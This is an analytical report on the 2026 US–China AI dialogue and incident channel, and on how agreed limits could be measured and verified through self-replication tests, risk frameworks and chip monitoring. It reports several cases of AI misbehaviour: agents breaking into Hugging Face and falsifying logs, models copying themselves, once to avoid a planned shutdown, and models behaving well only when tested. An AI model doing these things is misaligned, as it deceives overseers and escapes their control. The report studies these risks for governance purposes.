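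A graded scheme would also reopen the question of who stays ahead. Suppose an American company reaches the second level eight months before any Chinese one. If each company slows only when its own model reaches the level, the American company slows first and its Chinese rivals catch up, which Amodei's terms rule out. If every company must slow as soon as one reaches the level, Chinese developers must hold back because of a danger their own models do not yet pose, and stay in second place for as long as the slowdown lasts.

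## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

By the time Amodei published his plan, the American and Chinese governments had already agreed to hold AI talks. Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their meetings in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They set up a dialogue, announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and may have agreed on a rule for military AI. Neither publicly offered to slow AI development.

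### From Beijing to New York

Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two leading AI powers should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". Xinhua's report gives no date, agenda or list of participants for the dialogue.

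Specialists disagreed about how much to expect. A commentary from Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. In July another Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). But by the Commerce Ministry's count, the first session did not take place until September.

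That session was part of a round of trade talks. On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent suggested the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent described this as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty, and said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency".

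Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua's account, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention the American proposal. Within a week, however, Beijing had accepted the idea of a channel.

The choice of negotiators affects what such talks can achieve. In Geneva in 2024, the Foreign Ministry led a Chinese delegation that included technical ministries. In New York, the named participants were trade officials, although others may have attended. He Lifeng is powerful and ran China's planning agency until 2023, so he could probably tell the leadership what a limit on AI would cost the economy. A trade team is less suited to identifying which capabilities are dangerous.

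Greer said export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI talks. Leaving them out made a modest agreement easier, because the two sides did not have to settle their hardest dispute first. It also meant that Washington could not offer the concession China would most likely demand in return for slowing down.

### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi and Trump held talks at the White House on 24 September. Xi spoke of a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had earlier posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The newspaper took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails, though read literally it would mean a freeze. Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'* reports that Xi also said the two countries should draw on each other's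 strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, which was probably a complaint about the chip controls.

The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese list a day later in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table gives the American wording as quoted by Berkowitz and in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

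| Subject | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
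| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |
| Limits on development | None reported | None |

The two governments agreed on the substance, a promise to talk, which is the second of the five steps described at the start. The difference in names matters only because it shows that an agreement reported by the American side alone needs confirmation from Beijing. According to the White House fact sheet, both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese list did not include this agreement and kept using "AI". Trump said again in November that Xi liked the term, although the Chinese account of their Shenzhen meeting also used "AI".

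The Chinese list does not mention human control, although Xi had raised it at the White House, so either he did not seek a joint commitment on it or he did not get one. AI was seventh of the list's eight items. Xinhua added that the two countries' armed forces wanted to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### How an incident channel would work

Some people compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the direct link between Washington and Moscow for leaders in a crisis. An AI channel would instead mostly carry technical warnings and would need at least three things, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy who spoke to VOA.

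1. Domestic reporting. Each government would require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on a warning that it has not received.
2. A threshold. The two governments would agree on how serious an incident must be before one has to notify the other.
3. Staff. Each side would need technical specialists to send and receive the alerts. Triolo suggested that they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

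Domestic reporting depends on a company knowing what its systems have done. VOA notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company that relied on falsified logs could report an incident too late or inaccurately.

The threshold would determine how often the channel was used. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The table applies both ideas to four cases, of which only the first two happened.

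| Case | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Notify | Unclear |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health data portal | Don't notify, since the portal is in a third country | Unclear |
| An American agent enters a Chinese bank's network and leaves without doing damage | Notify | Don't notify |
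| A Chinese agent accidentally shuts down an American hospital | Notify | Notify |

The third case may be the most useful for safety, because near misses reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. It is also the one a government would be most tempted to keep quiet about. A low threshold would catch near misses, but could produce so many alerts that staff stopped taking them seriously.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. She said the two countries' leaders should hear quickly about either kind if it affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. But an accident and an attack can look the same to the victim, and an attacker would have good reason to call its attack an accident.

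A calculation with invented figures shows why the content of an alert matters. Suppose that China detects an intrusion from American servers and thinks it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Washington sends an alert calling it an accident. If it would do so in 90% of accidents and also in 60% of attacks, as cover, the probability that this was an accident rises from 50% to only 60%:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

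If the alert had to include technical records that an attacker could fake convincingly only 10% of the time, the probability would rise to 90%. But those records might reveal how the system worked and which flaws it exploited, and the other side could use that knowledge. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information.

Staffing may be harder for China. CnAISDA is the obvious Chinese partner for foreign safety institutes, but it has no known power to make companies report anything. The Cyberspace Administration has authority over companies, but mainly uses it to control online content. Beijing would have to choose between them, create a new office or get several bodies to cooperate.

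None of these parts was settled in September. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. InfoCom added that the White House had given no date for the channel to start. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reported that the fact sheet did not identify the agencies that would run the channel. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned concerns about AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, which suggests where the negotiators might begin.

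The channel would not restrain anyone, because a company could report an accident and resume training the same day. But it would provide evidence about whether China is willing to share bad news. Kendra Schaefer, the Trivium analyst, expected Beijing to close itself off after a serious incident. A prompt Chinese alert about a Chinese accident would count against that prediction and give Washington a reason to trust Chinese statements that are harder to check.

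### The missing November session

It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. Bessent said in a speech reported on 11 November that the two countries had set up the dialogue and were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). VOA had expected the next round around or during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. By early December no public report of a separate session, and no published results, had come to light. Officials may have met privately or missed the date. They may also have counted the presidents' own conversation as the session, since the Chinese list had promised only an "exchange".

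Bessent also said in his speech that he expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. This was the most promising item on the agenda. By comparing their tests in detail, officials would learn whether the tests measured the same dangers. Both countries could do this without showing each other a model or promising to stop if one failed.

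### Shenzhen and the military pledge

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The best-known result, an understanding on military AI, comes from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. He described it in three slightly different ways, as The Straits Times quotes him:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
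- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The third version would allow a general to order an offensive in which 500 drones choose their own targets, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first version could require a person to take part in every strike. Taken literally, it would also rule out ship defences that use AI to shoot down incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react, which neither navy would want to give up. The presidents therefore more likely had one of the narrower versions in mind, if they discussed the details at all.

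Bessent did not define a "major" operation or explain what involvement meant. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

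China's account is broader and vaguer. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), which cites Xinhua. China had used almost the same wording since 2023. It could cover military systems, but Xi did not name them in the published account, and Centrum.cz found no limits on them in the Foreign Ministry's version.

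By early December Beijing had apparently neither confirmed nor denied the military pledge. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published nearly identical sentences on nuclear weapons within about a day. China may have been content to let Bessent speak, or it may have disagreed with his wording. Xi may have said only that humans should control AI, and Bessent may have applied this to military operations. Bessent's version of the pledge covers far more than the Lima statement, but it is weaker evidence of Chinese restraint until Beijing confirms it.

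The presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and issued a three-way declaration. Global Times, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), reports that the three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration could have put the commitment on human control in writing, but the newspaper's summary does not mention that commitment.

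### Guardrails without a definition

Trump's remarks about AI rules were hard to reconcile. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presented this as a rejection of global rules. On the same day he and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump did not define them. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations.

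He repeated the idea at a White House press conference on 20 November. He said "super intelligence" might be "too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

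These remarks may mean that Trump opposes rules written by many governments but would accept a few agreed privately with Xi. If so, China would have to choose between its own positions. In September Guo had said that AI risks needed genuine multilateralism, and China's proposals treat the United Nations as the main forum. A two-country arrangement would leave out the developing countries whose support Beijing has been seeking. But it would also recognise China as America's equal in AI, which Beijing might value more.

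NPR called the announcement a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China in the AI race. It also reported that technical failures had been spreading in the United States, that he had replaced the White House's cyber director, and that voters from both parties had opposed the unlimited growth of data centres in the midterm elections. These domestic pressures may have made him more open to safeguards, but they might also fade before anyone negotiated them.

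### No offer to slow down

The American government's position on the pace of development was clearer than its position on guardrails. Arab48 reports that in September Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI but said the authorities could step in when necessary. At the November press conference he said the United States was leading and China was second, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins." He urged American communities to accept data centres if the companies paid them. He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which he presented as a way to keep investment in the United States. That policy could slow some projects if there was not enough power or land at home.

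China did not offer to slow down either. Xi asked for cooperation, human control and the prevention of misuse, and in May Guo had spoken of promoting AI's development. None of the published Chinese accounts of the three meetings mentions the speed of progress. Beijing also did not publicly take up Liu Chong's proposal that countries agree on terms for slowing or halting training.

In September, China could reasonably say that no government had asked it to slow down. By November its president had spoken directly with the American president, yet there is still no sign that either asked the other to slow down. Trump's belief that the winner of the AI race takes everything would also discourage a China that was willing to hold back only if the United States did. A Chinese official who heard his remarks would have put the chance of American restraint far below the two-thirds needed in the trust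 dilemma, and so would have chosen to race even while preferring joint restraint.

### The chip rules of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Such access lets a company train a model abroad without importing the chips into China. According to Mint, the administration also increased its scrutiny of processor exports to several countries.

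Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore tightening limits on China's access to chips while he led the American side of the AI dialogue. According to The Straits Times, Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose department had also helped draft the measures, sat beside Trump when Trump told Xi that the two leaders had "a very special relationship".

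China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute. China had a powerful one available, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire later in November. In Shenzhen, Xi referred to the dispute only indirectly, saying that the two countries should manage disagreements constructively to stop them from escalating.

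On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, though he added that China would then make its own. He offered no relief in return for cooperation on safety. Beijing still promised closer cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, much as it had set the chip dispute aside in Lima.

### Could the talks lead to limits?

Chris McGuire, a former American national security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September summit's results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China was behind but near enough to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder. He still saw value in talks that helped both governments understand the risks and built some confidence between them.

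Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States kept its technological advantage. That fairly describes what Bessent and Trump said in November. Those terms are also the main obstacle to a slowdown, since Beijing can accept an incident channel under them but would give up much more by agreeing to hold back its own companies. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen summit would not change Washington's choice to compete strategically with China.

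Other analysts set a lower standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them within its own system. Sisson said that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups because they could help keep disputes from escalating.

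The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for moving from warnings to limits during the Cold War. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and eight months later they signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arms. Both sets of agreements came out of negotiations on arms limits that had begun in 1969. The accident agreement was the easier part of a bargain that both governments already wanted, and it did not by itself persuade them to accept the harder part. No such negotiation was under way at the time of the 2026 AI talks.

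The talks could still produce some of the definitions a limit would need. Officials would have to agree on what makes an AI failure serious before they could set a threshold for incident alerts, and on which abilities are worth testing for before they could compare pre-release tests. They could later use the same definitions to decide when a developer should stop.

Upcoming political deadlines left them little time. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the summit of the Group of 20 major economies near Miami, which TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. As of early December, there was therefore no news on AI from the summit. The two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were likely to press for stricter chip controls when the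 new Congress took office that month.

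## Whether agreed limits could be measured and checked

If the talks between Washington and Beijing ever produced a limit on AI development, the governments would need a way to measure whether a system had crossed it, and each would need a way to check whether the other was complying. Chinese researchers have already done a good deal of the software testing that measurement requires. Checking compliance is closer to arms control, because it requires finding and watching computers on another country's territory. The two governments could agree completely on how to test for a dangerous ability and still be unable to examine each other's unreleased models.

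### The Fudan experiments on self-replication

The Beijing red lines of March 2024 rule out any system that can copy itself without human approval. Later that year, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether such systems already existed (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). The team gave each of two models ten attempts to create a separate, working copy of itself. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded nine times, and Llama 3.1-70B, from the American company Meta, succeeded five times. Neither model refused. Both were free to download and ranked below the leading commercial models of the time.

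In March 2025, the team published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They tested 32 models, again with ten trials each, and 11 replicated themselves at least once, though elsewhere the paper mentions 30 models and nine successes. The highest success rate it reports is 70%, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and a much larger model from the French company Mistral. Another Qwen model, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30% of its trials. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often, with a correlation of 0.69.

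A model that could copy itself one time in ten would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so some of the 21 models that never succeeded may have had the ability. The results also depended on the task. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 90% of trials in the first study but in at most 70% in the second, which required the copy to run in a separate computing environment.

The artificial setting matters more than the sample size. The researchers told the systems to replicate, gave them the access they needed, and isolated the trials from the outside world. A model spreading across the internet would have to find computing power that someone else was paying for and keep its copies running while people tried to remove them. Ordering a system to copy itself also arguably counts as approving the copy, which would put these trials outside the Beijing wording.

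The Beijing red line covers what a system is able to do, and a system that can copy itself when told to could presumably do so without being told. In their second study, Pan and colleagues also reported cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction, after learning during another task that people meant to shut it down. These cases show that such copying can happen, but not how often it would. The experiments are therefore good evidence that freely available models in 2024 had much of the technical skill needed to replicate themselves, but weak evidence that any of them would have escaped.

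OpenAI and Google had tested their own models on similar tasks and reported that the models could complete only a few of the steps. The Fudan team replied that the companies had probably failed to draw out their models' full abilities, and had published too little about their test set-ups for anyone to be sure. The two sides followed broadly the same procedure but reached opposite conclusions, and the Fudan team found the danger in weaker models. Under a treaty, a government that wanted its companies to pass could choose the less demanding test.

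The Fudan team estimates that models may have had the ability as early as June 2024, three months after the scientists in Beijing said that no system should have it. If the United States and China had adopted the scientists' wording that spring, within months they would have had to either act against ordinary models that anyone could download and nobody could recall, or rewrite the rule. Xudong Pan, the first author of both papers, evidently still considered red lines worthwhile, since he signed the call for verifiable ones in Shanghai in July 2025.

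### Yellow lines and red lines

Some Chinese researchers have added a warning level before the red line, because a limit is of little use if a developer discovers it only after crossing it. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) calls this level the "yellow line", and it works much like the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. The "45°" in the title refers to a graph of capability against safety, on which the two should advance together. Applied strictly, this principle would require a developer to slow down whenever its safety work fell behind.

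Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, built these thresholds into their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, whose second version came out in July 2026, sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapts it to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Concordia AI wrote this companion document with Zhipu AI, a developer whose leaders have signed many of the scientists' statements.

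| Zone | Meaning | Recommended treatment of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even if users remove the safeguards | Publish the model in full, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protection | Release the model in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | The risk is unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate the model again |

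The companion document asks developers to set lower thresholds for open-weight models. A company can watch for abuse and block users when it runs a model on its own servers, but not once it has published the weights. Developers should therefore test what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by retraining it, as well as how it behaves on release.

According to Tse and colleagues, the threshold also depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model could be acceptable in one year or country and unacceptable in another. This is sensible advice for a company, but it would cause disputes in a treaty. If a Chinese test showed that a model could help someone attack a power grid, Beijing could reply that its grid was well defended and the model was still in the yellow zone. Two rivals would probably need a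 cruder rule that depended only on what the model could do.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested many models against the thresholds. Its July 2025 report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covered seven areas of risk and found no model in the red zone. No model had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The London scientists' warning nine months later suggests that the cyberattack result was soon out of date.

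The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has more complex cyberattack scenarios and examines whether AI agents become less safe as they expand their own memory and tools. It also covers persuasion, deception and self-replication, and proposes ways to reduce these risks.

The Fudan team reported in December 2024 that two models had crossed a red line, while the Shanghai laboratory found in July 2025 that no model it tested had crossed any of the laboratory's own red lines. Both groups work in the same city and worry about the same kinds of danger. American and Chinese testers would find it harder to agree, because each side would also suspect the other's motives.

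### Whether crossing a line stops anyone

Neither Chinese document obliges a developer to stop training a model that enters the red zone. The general framework mentions restrictions on development as an extraordinary measure, and the open-weight version recommends suspending release. The developer decides whether to adopt the framework and what to do about the results.

Western developers' frameworks have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies publish them voluntarily and define their thresholds differently. Some frameworks include deleting a dangerous model, while others mention only pausing development. If Washington and Beijing each told their companies to follow their existing frameworks, the companies would face unequal limits.

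Zhipu AI's release of its GLM-5.3 model is an example of voluntary restraint. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, the company gave security partners access first. It then widened access, and Tse and colleagues write that it published the full model only after completing its safety evaluations. Zhipu accepted this delay in release without requiring an American company to do the same, but nothing in their account suggests that it slowed work on its next model.

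China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released in September 2026, also mentions the speed of AI progress as a concern in itself. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating through self-improvement, and adds that people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Amodei made a similar argument two days before the framework came out.

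The committee did not conclude that anyone should slow down. The first section of its framework calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", and makes preventing and defusing safety risks its starting point and goal. The framework also includes principles for grading risks, which officials could one day tie to a duty to stop. For now it is guidance, so its warning about speed is better evidence of officials' concerns than of what they would require.

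### Testing a rival's models

Chinese companies often publish their models, so an American laboratory can download one, remove its safeguards and measure what it can do without asking permission. A Chinese laboratory cannot do this with the best American models, because their makers keep them on their own servers. If the two countries agreed to ban a capability, the United States could at first check China's compliance much better than China could check America's.

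Ordinary access to a model through a website would not close this gap. Tse and colleagues explain that testing a model only by sending it questions sets a minimum for how dangerous it could be, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Estimating the worst case requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A Chinese inspector with that access could copy the weights, which are an American AI company's most valuable asset.

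Models have also become better at telling when someone is testing them. A system that behaves well only during an evaluation would mislead both its developer and a foreign inspector, so the result could be wrong even if neither government cheated. Testing published models would also reveal nothing about those that a company or an army kept secret. For these reasons, much of the research on verifying an AI agreement focuses on the chips and data centres that large training runs need, which are easier to count than abilities.

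### How long a forbidden training run would take

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a single model. China declares a cluster of 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run achieves 40% of that in practice. These are round figures chosen for illustration. The cluster performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second,

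and would therefore reach the ceiling after

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days.

An inspector who visited every three months could miss an entire forbidden run. The time gets longer if the cheating country uses fewer chips.

| Chips used for the forbidden run | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 declared chips | 29 days |
| 20,000 of the declared chips, while the rest do permitted work | 145 days |
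| 10,000 chips in a hidden cluster | 289 days |
| 1,000 chips in a hidden cluster | About 8 years |

A small hidden cluster would therefore matter little by itself. But ten clusters of 10,000 chips could together reach the ceiling in 29 days if the company could link them without losing speed. Inspectors would also have to add up all the computing used to train a model, because a company could otherwise stop just below the ceiling, rename the model and continue training it.

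A fixed ceiling on training compute would slow progress without stopping it. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs four times the ceiling today would fit under it in two years. The governments could lower the ceiling to compensate, or let it rise more slowly than training runs would otherwise grow. Either choice would let them adjust the pace of progress, but they would have to agree on how fast methods were improving, and companies try to keep that secret.

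### Finding and watching the chips

Any scheme would probably start with each country declaring its large data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and what the chips were being used for. Inspectors could then look for implausible entries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of checks, gives the example of an AI company claiming to spend $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

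A state that cheated would submit an otherwise accurate declaration that left out the sites it most wanted to hide, so inspectors would need ways to find them. They could track chips from the factory to the data centre, or ask suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment where they delivered it. Suppose a hidden cluster could be at any of 200 industrial sites and inspectors can visit 20 in a year. Choosing at random gives them a 10% chance of finding it that year. If supplier records narrow the list to 40 sites, the chance rises to 50%.

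The International Atomic Energy Agency compares a nuclear plant's design with the finished building, and inspectors could check data centres the same way for hidden rooms full of chips. After counting the chips, they would need to make sure that nobody moved them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes jointly monitored entrances, as in the START nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, and estimates that they could be ready in less than two years. Data centres already have fences and security cameras, though foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own cameras.

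Electricity is harder to hide than chips. If each chip in the declared cluster needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 140 megawatts, which the grid operator would certainly notice. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would draw only 14 megawatts and could pass for a factory. Inspectors can also misjudge how much computing a site does if they rely on power readings. If older chips used as much electricity for a third of the work, a site drawing the same 140 megawatts would take 87 days to reach the ceiling instead of 29. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and other chips, are difficult to assess.

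None of these checks reveals what the chips are computing. A company could train a prohibited model on chips it had declared for answering customers' questions, and the chip count and power supply might barely change. Inspectors could look for differences in how the chips communicate. Large training runs usually require thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer without exchanging data with the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips so that customer services still worked but prohibited training became impractical.

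A more direct method is to have each chip, or a device attached to it, record its work. The device could count calculations and sign the total with a secret key, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. It could also save occasional samples of a training run, which inspectors would repeat on a computer they trusted and compare the results. The device would have to resist tampering by an owner with a well-equipped laboratory and years to take it apart, and the records would be incomplete until a country had replaced or refitted its existing chips.

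| Method | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Each country's claimed computing power, and entries that contradict other evidence | Anything left out; false descriptions of the work |
| Supplier and delivery records | Large purchases that do not match the declaration | Old stockpiles, smuggled chips and home-made parts with no honest records |
| Inspection and design checks | The number and type of chips on the day; hidden rooms | Sites that nobody suspects; work between visits |
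| Cameras and monitored entrances | Chips moving in or out, and tampering | What the chips are calculating |
| Power monitoring | Large sites, and roughly how hard they are working | Small sites; the purpose of the work |
| Slower links between chips | Little by itself, but makes large training runs harder | Methods that need little communication |
| Workload records | How much computing a run used, and perhaps what it was for | Chips without the device, and successful tampering |

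The spread of training across many smaller clusters poses the greatest difficulty for such a scheme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says this makes inspections for hidden clusters less effective. It says that tracking chips from owner to owner and protecting whistleblowers could still work, because a company needs chips and engineers wherever it trains its models.

If the checks are not good enough, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This would make cheating much harder, but it would be extremely expensive for the owner. A government could support every other part of a verification scheme and still refuse to give foreigners the power to close its data centres.

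### How good the checks would need to be

Imperfect checks could still be enough to make restraint worthwhile. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a player holds back if it thinks the chance of the other doing the same is above two-thirds. Suppose American officials start at 60%, and that a year of checks would catch a cheating China with probability 40%. If the inspectors find nothing, the officials' estimate that China is complying becomes

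0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.6 / 0.84, or about 71%.

That is just above the threshold. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of detecting cheating, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A year with no detections would then raise the estimate to 87%. Chinese officials could use the same calculation to judge the United States.

The verification methods would not be fully independent, since a government able to falsify its supplier records could probably also prepare a site for inspection. Checks also need to be fast, because discovering a forbidden training run after a year is little help if the run takes 29 days and gives its owner a lasting advantage.

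### Chinese attitudes to inspection

The clearest Chinese support for intrusive checks comes from scientists. The full text of the Venice statement, which Gardels reproduced, lists independent audits, software records and "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips" among the possible methods. It also calls for international teams to develop the methods and try to defeat them. International involvement is important because a Chinese official would have little reason to trust a device that only Americans had designed and tested.

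The government has taken a more limited approach. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Beijing has not joined Anthropic in proposing independent monitors inside AI companies. It relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. These measures let Chinese authorities examine Chinese companies without requiring China to admit foreign inspectors. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 would also let each government decide what to tell the other.

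Chinese officials have already objected to American chips that might be used to monitor their owners. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill that would require exported AI chips to include location verification, to catch smugglers. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The agency cited the lawmakers' demand for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or any way for outsiders to switch them off.

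The episode does not show that Beijing would reject every kind of chip monitoring, because the proposed American feature was one-sided. It would have helped Washington enforce export controls without giving China any information about American data centres. But a device that reported a chip's workload would reveal far more than its location, so the same regulator would probably be even more suspicious of it. American officials would have similar doubts about records from Chinese-made chips, which are becoming more common as Beijing encourages its companies to buy domestic ones.

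A verification scheme designed jointly by China and the United States might satisfy both countries. In September 2026, a China Daily editorial quoted by CNA complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The newspaper was attacking American companies' plans to moderate AI development and did not offer inspections, but its complaint would also apply to any verification scheme that Washington wrote alone and asked Beijing to accept.

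China's record in other fields suggests that it accepts foreign inspectors when it has helped set the rules and other powers accept them too. It has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. During the 1996 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, it worried that rivals would use inspections to spy. It agreed to on-site inspections after negotiators changed the requirement for approving one from a simple majority of the 51-member executive council to 30 votes.

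### American reluctance to admit inspectors

The United States has also resisted inspections. In 2001 it rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought inspectors could expose defence work and commercial secrets. It accepts inspections of its chemical industry, but a 1998 law allows the president to refuse one that might threaten national security. If Congress attached the same power of refusal to an AI agreement, China could reasonably ask for it too, and both countries could then keep inspectors out of the data centres that mattered most.

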